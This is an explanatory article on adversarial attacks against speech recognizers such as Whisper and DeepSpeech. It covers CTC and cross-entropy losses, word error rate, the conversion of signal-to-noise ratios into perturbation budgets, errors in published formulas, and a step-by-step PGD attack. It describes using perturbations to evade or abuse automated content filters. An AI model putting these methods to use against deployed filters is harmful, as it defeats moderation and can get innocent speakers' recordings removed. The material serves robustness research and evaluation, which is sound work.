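# Untargeted PGD and targeted Carlini-Wagner attacks on speech recognizers, with signal-to-noise ratio as the measure of perturbation size

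## Speech recognizers, their training losses and the two kinds of attack

Speech recognizers turn recorded speech into text for uses such as automatic captions, dictation and voice assistants. An adversarial attack on a recognizer adds a small, computed noise to a recording so that the transcript comes out wrong but a listener notices little or nothing. Two methods dominate the research. Projected gradient descent (PGD) makes the transcript as wrong as it can within a fixed limit on the noise. The Carlini-Wagner attack, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, makes the recognizer output a sentence of the attacker's choice and then shrinks the noise.

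Both attacks reuse techniques developed for training speech recognizers, so it helps to know how a recognizer computes a transcript and how a training loss measures its errors.

### From samples to text

A digital recording is a list of numbers called samples, each giving the strength of the microphone's signal at one instant. The full list is the waveform, x. Recognizers commonly work with 16,000 samples a second, so five seconds of speech is a list of 80,000 numbers. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, attacked recordings whose samples are signed 16-bit integers, which are whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. An attacker computes a second list of the same length, the perturbation δ, and adds it to x sample by sample to get x + δ. Researchers usually state the size of δ as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, where a higher figure means a quieter perturbation.

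Most recognizers first convert the samples into a description of which pitches are present at which moment. Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, is a good example because many later attacks target it. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2022) describes how Whisper cuts the audio into overlapping 25-millisecond windows, one starting every 10 milliseconds. For each window, a Fourier transform computes the sound's energy at each frequency, and a bank of filters adds up that energy in 80 bands, narrow for low pitches and wide for high ones. The logarithms of those 80 sums form one frame, and the frames side by side form a log-mel spectrogram.

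Whisper takes in 30 seconds of audio at a time, or 3,000 frames. As Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe in *Speech and Language Processing*, two convolutional layers, which slide small sets of weights along the frames, then halve the sequence to 1,500 steps. An encoder network turns these steps into a sequence of vectors, and a decoder network then outputs the transcript piece by piece until it produces an end marker. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) attacks two of the smaller Whisper models, tiny and small. Some other recognizers skip the spectrogram. HuBERT, for instance, passes the raw samples through seven convolutional layers that learn to extract spectral information.

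Whether or not a recognizer computes a spectrogram, every step from the waveform to the output has a derivative, except at isolated points where software uses a substitute value. The Fourier transform and the filters are weighted sums, the logarithm is a smooth function, and the network's layers multiply, add and apply other simple functions. Software uses the chain rule to multiply the derivatives together from the output back to the input. The result is a gradient, which contains one number for each of the 80,000 samples. Each number measures how a tiny change in that sample would change the output.

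Training uses the same calculation but stops at the model's weights. As Hugh Zhang explained in *Speech recognition systems are now vulnerable to adversarial attacks* (The Gradient, 2018), training holds the data fixed and updates the model, while an attack does the reverse. It was not certain that this would work on speech, because researchers studying hidden voice commands had found it hard to optimise through the spectral features. Carlini and Wagner had to differentiate through the entire chain, from the final error measure back to the individual samples.

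Unlike the earlier steps, a recognizer's final step has no useful slope, because it picks particular letters or words, and each pick either changes or stays the same. Attackers instead differentiate the loss, a single number that developers compute from the model's probabilities before this step.

### The CTC loss

The loss measures how little probability a model gives to a particular transcript, and training lowers it for the correct transcript. This is more complicated in speech because a transcript does not record which letter belongs to which moment of the audio. Hannun (2017) points out in *Sequence Modeling With CTC* that speaking rates vary too much for a fixed rule such as "one letter for every ten frames", and that marking each letter's position by hand would take far too long for any sizeable dataset.

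Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) gets round the problem by counting every possible placement of the letters. For each frame, a CTC model outputs a probability for every character and for one extra symbol, the blank, which stands for no character at all. An alignment assigns one symbol to each frame. To turn an alignment into text, one first merges neighbouring copies of the same symbol and then deletes the blanks. Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-End Speech Recognition*, give an alignment of ten frames for the word "see", here with a hyphen for the blank:

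`s - - e e - e e - -`

Merging the repeats leaves `s - e - e -`, and deleting the blanks leaves "see". Without the blank between them, the two runs of "e" would merge and the word would come out as "se".

The probability of one alignment is the product of its symbols' probabilities, frame by frame. The probability of a transcript y is the sum over all the alignments that collapse to it, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that sum:

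P(y | x) = sum, over all alignments of y, of p₁(a₁) × p₂(a₂) × … × pₙ(aₙ)

CTC loss = −log P(y | x)

For example, with two frames and the one-letter transcript "a", three alignments collapse to the transcript: `a a`, `a -` and `- a`, where `-` is the blank. If the model gives "a" a probability of 0.6 in the first frame and 0.5 in the second, with the rest on the blank, the alignments have probabilities of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.20. These add up to 0.80, so the loss is −ln 0.80, or about 0.22. The loss would be zero if the model were certain of "a".

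Real recordings have far too many alignments to list. Hannun puts the number at around 10⁴⁰ for 100 frames and 50 characters. Dynamic programming, a standard shortcut, computes the sum efficiently by merging alignments that have produced the same text by the same frame. Because the loss consists of sums and products followed by a logarithm, it has a gradient, which both developers and attackers can use.

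CTC also makes the strong assumption that, given the audio, the symbol in one frame does not depend on the symbols in the others. In Hannun's example, a speaker says "triple A", for which "triple A" and "AAA" are both correct transcripts. If the first letter is "A", the next should also be "A" and not "r", but a CTC model cannot make one choice depend on the other. DeepSpeech, whose Mozilla version Carlini and Wagner attacked, is a CTC model, as are recognizers made by fine-tuning HuBERT or the similar wav2vec 2.0 with CTC loss.

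### The encoder-decoder loss

Whisper belongs to another family, the encoder-decoder models, in which each output depends on the ones before it. The decoder produces one token at a time, each a word or piece of a word. To choose the next token, it uses the tokens already in the transcript and the encoder's vectors, giving more weight to the vectors most relevant to the next word. The model needs no explicit alignment between audio and text, and an end token marks where the transcript stops.

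The training loss here is cross-entropy. For each position in the transcript, one takes the probability that the model gives to the correct token and computes its negative logarithm. The loss for the sentence is the sum:

loss = −log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | y₁, x) − … − log p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, x)

Suppose the correct transcript is "it's time" and the three tokens are "it's", "time" and the end token. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95, the loss is 0.11 + 0.22 + 0.05, or about 0.38.

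When developers compute the probability of the third token, they normally put the correct first and second tokens after the bar, even if the model on its own would have output something else. This is called teacher forcing. An attacker who wants a particular sentence does the same with the earlier tokens of that sentence. If every token of the sentence is then the most probable one at its position, a decoder that always takes the most probable token will reproduce the whole sentence, because each output becomes context for the next. For an attacker who only wants errors, one wrong token early on may cause others, since it gives the decoder a false context for the rest.

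*End-to-End Speech Recognition from Federated Acoustic Models* (2021) describes a widespread recipe that trains an encoder-decoder model on a weighted sum of the two losses, cross-entropy and CTC. The CTC term forces letters and audio into the same order, which helps early in training, when the decoder has not yet learned which stretch of sound goes with which word.

Turning probabilities into a transcript is called decoding. Greedy decoding takes the most probable symbol at each step and never revises that choice. Beam search keeps several of the most probable partial transcripts, extends each, drops the least probable and outputs the best complete one.

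### Word error rate

The usual score for a transcript is the word error rate (WER). One finds the smallest number of word substitutions, deletions and insertions that separates the recognizer's output from a correct reference transcript, and divides it by the number of words in the reference:

WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the reference

If the five-word reference is "please call me after lunch" and the recognizer outputs "please call her after", it has substituted one word and deleted another, so the WER is 2/5, or 40%. An empty transcript has five deletions and a WER of 100%. If the output is "the police called in half a dozen", no word matches, and the five substitutions and two insertions give a WER of 7/5, or 140%. Experiments also produce WERs above 100%. *There is more than one kind of robustness* (Olivier and Raj, 2022) reports 115% for Whisper's smallest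 English-only model under an untargeted attack.

Jurafsky and Martin list word error rates reported around 2023 and 2024 for unattacked speech: 1.4% on clearly read audiobooks, 5.8% on telephone conversations between strangers and 25.5% on dinner parties recorded with distant microphones. A WER of 25% under attack is therefore far above normal for an audiobook but typical for a dinner party, so an attack result means little without the rate on the same recordings before the attack.

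WER also counts differences that no reader would care about. In Zhang's example, a recognizer transcribes "I'm taking a walk in Central Park" as "I am taking a walk in Central Park". That is one substitution and one insertion against seven words, so the WER is 29% even though the meaning is the same. Radford and colleagues standardised spelling and formatting before scoring Whisper to avoid this problem, which reduced the measured error rate by as much as half on several datasets.

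### White-box access and the attacker's two aims

In their standard form, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack are white-box attacks, which means they use full access to the model's weights to compute gradients. An attacker may not have this access to a secret commercial model, but anyone can get it for Whisper, because OpenAI published the weights. An attacker who knows the model may still not know about a defence around it. An attack redesigned to counter a particular defence is called adaptive.

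An untargeted attack, or denial of service, succeeds when the recognizer outputs any badly wrong transcript. The attacker adjusts δ to increase the loss for the correct transcript. A targeted attack succeeds only when the recognizer outputs a sentence the attacker chose beforehand, so the attacker adjusts δ to decrease the loss for that sentence.

A targeted attack is much harder than an untargeted one. DeepSpeech spells with 26 letters and a space, which allows roughly 10⁴³ strings of 30 characters. An untargeted attack can end on almost any of them, while a targeted attack has to end on one. This count exaggerates the difference a little, because the attack follows the gradient of the loss towards the chosen sentence instead of searching through all the strings. But every character still has to be right at the same time, since Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful only if the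 output matched the target exactly, with no wrong or extra characters.

In Carlini and Wagner's experiments, a single step along the sign of the gradient, a quick method that works well on images, caused some transcription errors but did not produce chosen sentences. The loss for the target fell at first, then levelled off long before the transcript changed to the target. Houdini, which they describe as the best targeted attack on speech before theirs, could only produce phrases that sounded similar to the original.

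An untargeted attack could be useful to an attacker if it garbles most of the words in a transcript. Carlini and Wagner thought untargeted attacks usually uninteresting in audio, since turning "test sentence" into "test sentense" does little for an attacker. That is fair if any error counts as success, but much less convincing when most of the words are wrong. Olivier and Raj give the plausible example of an online platform that automatically transcribes uploads and removes those with hateful content. An uploader can add a perturbation that garbles the transcript, so the filter finds nothing to remove although human listeners still hear every word. WER is an imperfect guide to this danger, because the uploader only needs the few words that trigger the filter to go missing. A targeted attack can turn the same filter against an innocent speaker by altering a harmless recording so that its transcript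 contains hateful language and the platform takes it down.

In both of these cases the recognizer receives the altered file as data. Most of the research also assumes that x + δ arrives digitally, with no loudspeaker, room or microphone in between. Carlini and Wagner reported that their examples stopped working when played aloud. Olivier and Raj wrote in 2022 that attacking Whisper over the air as people speak was not yet feasible with their methods, which need time to compute a new perturbation for each recording, but they noted that other researchers had managed over-the-air attacks on other recognizers. The digital assumption is close to realistic for an upload filter, although a platform may compress the file first. Carlini and Wagner made examples that survived MP3 compression, but the perturbation had to be noticeably louder.

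## Signal-to-noise ratio as a limit on the perturbation

Loud enough noise can ruin any transcript, so an adversarial attack is of interest only when its perturbation is small. An experimenter therefore needs a measure of the perturbation's size and, for PGD, a limit set in advance. The usual measure is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares the strength of the recording with the strength of the perturbation. Papers compute it in different ways, and some report decibel figures that are not SNRs.

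### From a ratio in decibels to an L2 budget

The strength of a waveform here means its L2 norm, written ‖x‖₂. To compute it, one squares every sample, adds up the squares and takes the square root. The SNR is then

SNR = 20 · log₁₀(‖x‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂)

and its unit is the decibel (dB). At 0 dB the perturbation is as strong as the recording, and below 0 dB it is stronger. Because the scale is logarithmic, adding a fixed number of decibels always divides the noise by the same factor. An extra 20 dB divides its amplitude by ten, and an extra 6 dB divides it by two (more exactly by 1.995).

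*SirenAttack* (2019) gives the formula as 10 · log₁₀(Pₓ / P_δ), where P is the power, the average of the squared samples. This gives the same result as the formula with norms. The recording and the perturbation have the same number of samples, so the ratio of their powers is the square of the ratio of their norms, and squaring a number doubles its logarithm. Mixing the two forms by putting 10 in front of a ratio of norms turns 30 dB into 15 dB.

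To use an SNR of s decibels as a limit, one solves the definition for the size of the perturbation:

20 · log₁₀(‖x‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂) ≥ s

‖x‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂ ≥ 10^(s/20)

‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖x‖₂ / 10^(s/20) = ε

*Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (2026) computes the L2 budget ε in this way for each recording.

For example, a 10-second recording at 16,000 samples a second has N = 160,000 samples. If each sample lies between −1 and 1, the recording might have a root-mean-square (RMS) level, the square root of the average squared sample, of 0.06. Its L2 norm is the RMS level times √N, so ‖x‖₂ = 0.06 × √160,000 = 0.06 × 400 = 24. For an SNR of 30 dB, this norm is divided by 10^(30/20) ≈ 31.6, which limits the perturbation's L2 norm to 24 / 31.6 ≈ 0.759.

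The table gives the budget for this recording at several SNRs. Its last column holds a limit on single samples, derived further down.

| SNR | Recording's amplitude over the noise's | L2 budget | Per-sample limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 dB | 10 | 2.40 | 0.0060 |
| 27 dB | 22.4 | 1.07 | 0.0027 |
| 30 dB | 31.6 | 0.759 | 0.0019 |
| 36 dB | 63.1 | 0.380 | 0.00095 |
| 40 dB | 100 | 0.240 | 0.0006 |

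A perturbation can be smaller than the limit ε. The 2026 anomaly-detection paper rescales some kinds of random noise to a size of exactly ε, but for Gaussian noise it treats ε as a maximum and shrinks only the samples that exceed it. It then clips the perturbed waveform to the range from −1 to 1. Clipping can only bring x + δ closer to x, so the measured SNR may be slightly higher than the requested SNR.

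It matters whether an SNR in a results table was set before the attack or measured after it. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, compared several attacks on seven recognizers. They fixed the SNR of their L2 PGD attack beforehand and recorded how many errors the attack caused. For the Carlini-Wagner attack, they measured the SNR afterward.

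### Why the limit should depend on the recording

Some experiments use a fixed budget, which is simpler. *Mel Frequency Spectral Domain Defenses against Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems* (Mehlman, Sreeram and colleagues, 2022) limited its untargeted attacks to L2 norms of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 whatever the recording. For the 10-second example, a budget of 1.0 gives an SNR of 27.6 dB. If the same person speaks half as loudly, ‖x‖₂ falls to 12 and the SNR falls to 21.6 dB. A recording at the original level but only 2.5 seconds long has the same norm and SNR, because a quarter of the samples gives half the norm. In both cases the attacker can add twice as much noise relative to the speech, so an average over many recordings mixes easy cases with hard ones.

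Under an SNR limit, the allowed perturbation scales with the recording. Turning the volume up multiplies x and δ by the same number, which doesn't change their ratio. Lengthening a recording at a steady level also raises both norms by the same factor. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021), which tests a defence based on adding random noise, therefore describes SNR as normalised by utterance length.

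The ratio also does not depend on the file format. The per-sample limit of 0.0019 becomes about 62 on Carlini and Wagner's 16-bit scale, so a paper that gives a fixed limit must also state the scale. A ratio of 30 dB means the same on both scales.

SNR makes it possible to compare attacks that work in different ways. Armory's *Audio ASR Baseline Evaluation*, a set of reference results from a software framework for testing attacks and defences, lists attacks on the recognizer DeepSpeech 2 by their SNR. One of them, Kenansville, uses no gradients and removes the weakest frequency components of the speech. At 20 dB it raised the WER from 10% to 27%, while untargeted PGD at 20 dB raised it to 46%. PGD did more damage at the same SNR, though the exact gap is uncertain because the test sets differed in size (1,000 recordings for Kenansville and 100 for PGD).

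In one paper, Mehlman and colleagues used fixed budgets for untargeted PGD attacks and SNR limits of 20, 30 and 40 dB for targeted PGD attacks. To compare the two sets of results, a reader has to convert one kind of limit into the other, which requires the norm of each recording.

### A limit on every sample

The L2 budget limits the total size of the perturbation but not how the attacker distributes it over the recording. In the example, an attacker could in principle put the whole 0.759 into a single sample and leave the other 159,999 unchanged, which would sound like a click. More realistically, noise confined to one tenth of the recording can have √10 (about 3.2) times the amplitude of noise spread over all of it at the same SNR.

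Many experiments instead limit the L∞ norm, the largest absolute value of any sample in δ. To tie such a limit to an SNR, consider the worst case, in which every sample of the perturbation sits at the limit, some at +ε and some at −ε. The L2 norm of that perturbation is ε · √N. For the SNR to be at least s, this norm must not exceed the L2 budget:

ε · √N ≤ ‖x‖₂ / 10^(s/20)

ε ≤ (‖x‖₂ / √N) / 10^(s/20) = RMS(x) / 10^(s/20)

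For 30 dB the example gives 0.06 / 31.6 = 0.0019.

*TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks that carry over from public models to privately fine-tuned ones, uses this limit with s = 27. The paper gives the limit as √(P(x) / 10^(27/10)), where P(x) is the mean power of the recording. This equals the RMS level divided by 10^(27/20), because the RMS level is the square root of the mean power. On the example recording the limit is 0.0027.

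This per-sample limit guarantees an SNR of at least 27 dB, but it also excludes some perturbations that meet that requirement, such as noise that is strong in one place and absent elsewhere. The perturbations within an L2 limit form a ball, and those within the L∞ limit form a box that fits inside the ball and touches it only at the corners. With a perfect search, an attacker restricted to the box can therefore never do better than one who can use the whole ball.

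Padding a recording with silence lowers the per-sample limit but leaves the L2 budget unchanged. Whisper, for instance, pads recordings shorter than its 30-second input. Adding 20 seconds of silence to the example leaves ‖x‖₂ at 24 and the L2 budget at 0.759, because zeros add nothing to a sum of squares. But N triples, so the RMS level drops from 0.06 to 0.035 and the per-sample limit for 30 dB drops from 0.0019 to 0.0011. The per-sample limit is 4.8 dB lower if a program computes it after padding rather than before.

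### An L∞ limit gives a minimum SNR

Only a perturbation with every sample at ±ε has the SNR in the formula. Any other perturbation within the limit is weaker, so its SNR is higher. For example, a perturbation with samples spread evenly between −ε and ε has an RMS level of ε / √3 and an SNR 4.8 dB above the minimum.

Attacks held to the same L∞ limit can differ greatly in SNR. *Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems* (2020) compares several attacks under the same limits on systems that identify who is speaking. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a single-step attack, changes practically every sample by the full limit. The L∞ version of the Carlini-Wagner attack had a mean SNR about 30 dB higher than FGSM and PGD, so its noise had roughly one thirtieth the amplitude. The paper suggests this is probably because only the Carlini-Wagner attack tries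 to shrink its perturbation below the limit.

An L2 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack in the same study kept the SNR near 75 dB. On a recording as loud as the 10-second example, noise at that SNR has an RMS level of about a third of one 16-bit step. Saving the attacked waveform as a 16-bit file would round most of the perturbation away, so an attack at this SNR that works on the waveform in memory may well fail on the saved file.

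An L∞ limit does not determine the SNR, so authors who use one have to measure the SNR separately. Olivier and Raj report average SNRs of 38 dB for a limit of 0.005 and 49 dB for a limit of 0.0015 in their study of Whisper. For the example recording, the conversion formula gives minimum SNRs of only 21.6 and 32 dB. A minimum of 38 dB at a limit of 0.005 would need a recording with an RMS level of 0.4, which is extremely loud on a scale that ends at 1. So either the perturbations were much smaller than the limit allowed, about 15% of it on a recording like the example, or the reported averages are too high.

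The error rates in the same study give some reason to doubt the averages. On all ten models, L∞ PGD with the limit of 0.0015 caused more errors than L2 PGD at 40 dB. A perturbation with an SNR of 49 dB also satisfies a limit of 40 dB, so the L2 attack could have used the same perturbation or a stronger one. Perhaps the L2 attack failed to find an effective perturbation, but the result would also be unsurprising if the L∞ perturbations were actually louder.

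Experiments by Mehlman and colleagues make the second explanation more plausible. They attacked an undefended DeepSpeech 2 model under five fixed limits on the perturbation. For each limit, the next table lists the error rates they measured, the largest L2 norm the limit permits over 10 seconds, and the resulting minimum SNR for the example recording.

| Limit | Largest ‖δ‖₂ over 10 seconds | Minimum SNR, example recording | WER measured |
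|---|---|---|---|
| L2 norm of 0.5 | 0.5 | 33.6 dB | 57.1% |
| L2 norm of 1.0 | 1.0 | 27.6 dB | 76.0% |
| L2 norm of 1.5 | 1.5 | 24.1 dB | 87.9% |
| L∞ norm of 0.005 | 2.0 | 21.6 dB | 96.3% |
| L∞ norm of 0.01 | 4.0 | 15.6 dB | 115.4% |

The error rate rises steadily with the largest permitted norm across both kinds of limit. The order of the rows is the same for any recording longer than about 5.6 seconds. Perturbations under the L∞ limit of 0.005 caused many more errors than those under the L2 limit of 0.5, whereas one would expect fewer if their SNR had really been as high as 38 dB. This evidence is indirect and comes from a different recognizer, but it suggests that L∞ PGD tends to use most of its allowance, and that the minimum SNR is then a fair estimate of the actual SNR.

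### Mistakes in the printed formulas

The most damaging conversion mistake is to apply the L2 budget to each sample. In the example, this limits every sample to 0.759 instead of the correct 0.0019. The limit is too high by a factor of √N, here 400, which is 52 dB. An experimenter who believed the SNR was at least 30 dB would have guaranteed only −22 dB, at which the noise has more than twelve times the amplitude of the speech. The factor also grows with the length of the recording, so a 40-second recording at the same level would get a limit twice as high. The reverse mistake, using 0.0019 as the L2 budget, would hold the attacker to an SNR of at least 82 dB and make almost any recognizer look robust.

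*Sequential Randomized Smoothing* gives a formula of the first kind. The paper defines SNR correctly but gives the L∞ bound as ‖x‖₂ / SNR. This omits the division by √N and divides by the SNR in decibels instead of by 10^(SNR/20). The second error is easy to miss at 30 dB, where 10^(SNR/20) is 31.6, but at 40 dB it is 100. For the example recording, the printed bound is 0.8 at 30 dB and 1.2 at 20 dB, and the latter exceeds the largest value a sample can have.

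The experiments probably did not use this bound as printed, because noise of that size would drown out the speech and leave nothing for a defence to recover. The formula does not show which limit the program used instead, and the possible corrections give very different limits, so the only way to find out is to check the released code.

The misprint in Olivier and Raj's comparison of attacks is harmless by contrast. It puts the 20 inside the logarithm, so the definition of SNR reads log₁₀(20 · ‖x‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂). For a perturbation at 30 dB, this expression yields 2.8. It would yield 30 only if the recording were 5 × 10²⁸ times as strong as the noise. The paper gives the L2 budget correctly as ‖x‖₂ / 10^(SNR/20), and it sets its L∞ limits without converting from SNR. If the program followed the budget formula, the misprint affected no result.

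Their Whisper paper defines SNR correctly, as 20 times a difference of logarithms. However, the text gives the SNR settings of the L2 attack as 30 and 40 dB, while the results table has columns for 35 and 40 dB. A 5 dB difference changes the noise amplitude by a factor of 1.8, which is enough to matter when comparing these error rates with those from another study.

### Carlini and Wagner's decibels are a ratio of peaks

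In 2018 Carlini and Wagner measured their perturbations in decibels too, but with a different quantity. They defined the level of a waveform by its largest sample alone, and the distortion as the difference between two such levels:

dB(x) = max over i of 20 · log₁₀(xᵢ)

dBₓ(δ) = dB(δ) − dB(x)

Here xᵢ must mean the sample's absolute value, since a negative number has no real logarithm. The result is negative whenever the perturbation's peak is lower than the recording's, and it becomes more negative as the perturbation gets quieter. The first version of Carlini and Wagner's attack averaged −31 dB, with 95% of cases between −15 and −45 dB, and a version with an improved loss averaged −38 dB.

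It is tempting to drop the minus sign and call −31 dB an SNR of 31 dB. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing* reads the figures in this way, as SNRs of 30 to 40 dB. To see what is wrong with that, one needs the crest factor, which is the ratio of a waveform's peak to its RMS level, expressed in decibels:

C(x) = 20 · log₁₀(peak of x / RMS of x)

The peak level of a waveform in decibels is therefore its RMS level in decibels plus its crest factor. Putting this into Carlini and Wagner's definition for both waveforms gives

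dBₓ(δ) = [RMS level of δ + C(δ)] − [RMS level of x + C(x)]

The difference between the RMS level of x and the RMS level of δ is the SNR, so

dBₓ(δ) = −SNR + C(δ) − C(x)

SNR = −dBₓ(δ) − C(x) + C(δ)

The two measures agree, apart from the sign, only if the recording and the perturbation have the same crest factor, which there is no reason to expect. Speech alternates between loud vowels, soft consonants and pauses, so its peaks are far above its average level. A perturbation may have a much more even level.

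Suppose the loudest sample of the 10-second example is 0.6, ten times the example's RMS level, so its crest factor is 20 dB. A distortion of −31 dB then means that the largest sample of the perturbation is 0.6 / 35.5 = 0.0169. If every sample of the perturbation has this magnitude, its crest factor is 0 dB and the SNR is 31 − 20 + 0 = 11 dB. If its peak is four times its RMS level, its crest factor is 12 dB and the SNR is 23 dB. If it consists of a few sharp spikes with a crest factor of 25 dB, the SNR is 36 dB. All three perturbations have a distortion of −31 dB, but the RMS amplitude of the first is almost eighteen times that of the last.

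Carlini and Wagner's average of −31 dB is therefore not equivalent to an SNR of 31 dB, except by coincidence, and the published averages alone are not enough to tell whether the true SNR is higher or lower. Finding out requires computing it from the waveforms, which is feasible because they released their code and data. Until someone does, comparing the −31 dB with the 35 or 40 dB of a later attack is not a safe way to conclude that attacks have become quieter.

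A ratio of peaks also depends heavily on a single sample. If someone taps the microphone and the tap is twice as loud as the loudest vowel, the distortion improves by 6 dB although neither the speech nor the perturbation has changed. A short tap barely changes the SNR, which averages over all 160,000 samples.

Carlini and Wagner chose this measure to follow the convention in research on images, where the usual measure is the largest change to any pixel. Their attack requires dBₓ(δ) to stay below a threshold τ, which is an L∞ limit in proportion to the recording's peak. With a τ of −31 dB, the limit for the example recording is the 0.0169 above. The per-sample limit that guarantees an SNR of 31 dB is 0.0017, which is lower by a factor of ten, the recording's crest factor.

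### Segmental SNR and noise in the pauses

Even a correct SNR is a single number for the whole recording, and the loud parts dominate it. Noise in the pauses can be easier to hear because no speech masks it.

Suppose the example recording consists of 5 seconds of speech and 5 seconds of near silence, with faint background noise at an RMS level of 0.0006. The speech must have an RMS level of 0.085 to keep the overall level at 0.06. A steady perturbation with an RMS level of 0.0019 then gives an overall SNR of 30 dB. The SNR is 33 dB during the speech but −10 dB during the pause, where the perturbation has about three times the amplitude of the background noise. If an attacker moved the whole perturbation into the pause, the SNR there would drop to −13 dB, but the overall SNR would still be 30 dB.

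Segmental SNR reduces this problem by computing a ratio for each short stretch of the recording and then averaging the decibels. Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020), in *IMPERIO*, a study of targeted attacks played through loudspeakers, define it for K segments of T samples each. In words, their formula is:

SNRseg = (1/K) · sum over all segments of 10 · log₁₀(energy of x in the segment / energy of δ in the segment)

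where the energy is the sum of the squared samples. In the half-silent recording with steady noise, half of the segments have an SNR of 33 dB and half have −10 dB, so the segmental SNR is 11.5 dB. The overall SNR of 30 dB gave no hint of the pause.

When the noise is equally strong in every segment, the segmental figure is never higher than the overall one, because the average of several logarithms is at most the logarithm of the average. The two figures get closer as the loudness of the noise follows that of the speech. Schönherr and colleagues prefer the segmental measure when the noise follows the speech in this way, as it did in their experiments.

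Segmental SNR fails if the perturbation is exactly zero in one segment, because the ratio there is infinite and so is the average. In the case above, where the attacker puts all the noise into the pause, the formula would therefore give a perfect score to a perturbation that is easy to hear. If the recording contains digital silence, the ratio in that segment is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. A program has to skip such segments or cap their values, so the result depends on that rule as well as on the segment length.

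Figures from the two measures are not directly comparable. For speech recordings attacked with their shortest simulated room echo, Schönherr and colleagues report a segmental SNR of 7.6 dB, with a spread of 6.7 dB either way. They computed it after applying the measured acoustics of the room to both the original and the attacked signal, since a listener in that room hears both in this form. The perturbations were certainly strong, because they had to work after being played through a loudspeaker and picked up by a microphone. But part of the gap between 7.6 dB and the 30 or 40 dB of a purely digital attack may come from how the SNR was measured, because the choice of formula alone accounts for 18.5 dB in the half-silent example.

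## The untargeted PGD attack, step by step

Once an SNR has fixed the budget ε, PGD searches inside it for the perturbation that raises the recognizer's loss on the correct transcript the most. In symbols, the attacker wants to

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where f is the recognizer, y the correct transcript, L the training loss and ‖δ‖ either the L2 or the L∞ norm. Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network, so PGD climbs towards a solution in small steps. Speech researchers usually credit the method to Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, and they have changed little in it since. In 2026 Nafez and colleagues still describe the same loop.

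### The algorithm

The attacker chooses a step size α and a number of steps K, and then proceeds as follows.

1. Set δ to zero, or to random noise inside the budget.
2. Run the recognizer on x + δ, compute the loss for the correct transcript, and compute its gradient g with respect to the samples.
3. Take a step that raises the loss. For the L2 norm, divide the gradient by its own length: δ ← δ + α · g / ‖g‖₂. For the L∞ norm, keep only the signs: δ ← δ + α · sign(g).
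4. Project δ back into the budget. For the L2 norm, if ‖δ‖₂ exceeds ε, multiply every sample of δ by ε / ‖δ‖₂. For the L∞ norm, replace every sample above ε by ε and every sample below −ε by −ε.
5. If any sample of x + δ falls outside the range that the audio format allows, clip it.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until K steps are done, then transcribe x + δ and compute the WER.

Both forms of step 3 follow from one rule, which *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) states for any norm. The step follows the direction that increases the loss fastest, scaled to unit length in that norm. Near the current waveform, the loss changes almost linearly, so a small change d raises it by about g · d, the sum of the products of matching samples in the gradient g and in d. Suppose a waveform has three samples and the gradient is (3, −4, 12). The gradient's L2 norm is 13, so the L2 direction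 is (0.23, −0.31, 0.92), and most of the change goes into the third sample, which affects the loss most. Under an L∞ limit, changing one sample doesn't reduce how much the others can change, so the best direction is (1, −1, 1), which moves every sample by the full step.

Both forms ignore the gradient's magnitude. This helps the attacker because the gradient is very small when the recognizer is almost certain of the correct transcript, and a step proportional to it would hardly change the waveform.

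### One projection in numbers

The 10-second example recording has an L2 budget of 0.759 at 30 dB, and each step is one tenth of that, or 0.0759. Suppose δ is already at the limit and the next step is at right angles to δ. The new norm is √(0.759² + 0.0759²) = 0.7628, so the projection multiplies every sample of δ by 0.759 / 0.7628 = 0.995. The perturbation is then as loud as before but has a slightly different shape.

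If the gradient points in exactly the same direction as δ, the step raises the norm to 0.835, and the projection multiplies by 0.909, returning δ to where it was. Once δ is at the norm limit, only the part of a step perpendicular to δ has any effect, and the attack stops making progress when that part is zero.

For the L∞ norm, the limit is 0.0019 and the step size is one tenth of that, 0.00019. If three samples of δ are 0.00185, −0.00190 and 0.00040, and the gradient's signs are +, − and −, the step changes them to 0.00204, −0.00209 and 0.00021. Clipping then sets the first two to 0.0019 and −0.0019 and leaves the third unchanged. Because clipping affects only the samples over the limit, it can change the direction of δ as well as its size, unlike L2 projection, which shrinks all samples by the same factor.

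### Why a higher loss need not mean more wrong words

For a CTC model, L is the CTC loss. A perturbation that only delays each letter by a frame barely raises this loss, because the delayed letters are another alignment of the same text, so PGD has to make all the likely alignments improbable. Greedy decoding uses the same frame probabilities as the loss, because no frame's output depends on the letters before it.

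For an encoder-decoder model, L is the cross-entropy. In their comparison of seven recognizers, Olivier and Raj used it alone even for models trained on both losses. Cross-entropy is less closely linked to word errors. Suppose the correct transcript has ten tokens, each a whole word, and the model gives each a probability of 0.95. The table compares three possible perturbations. A token counts as wrong if another token is more probable in its place.

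| Effect of the perturbation | Loss | Wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0 |
| One token falls to 0.0001, the rest stay at 0.95 | 9.67 | 1 |
| All ten fall to 0.45, each behind a rival at 0.50 | 7.99 | 10 |
| All ten fall to 0.55 | 5.98 | 0 |

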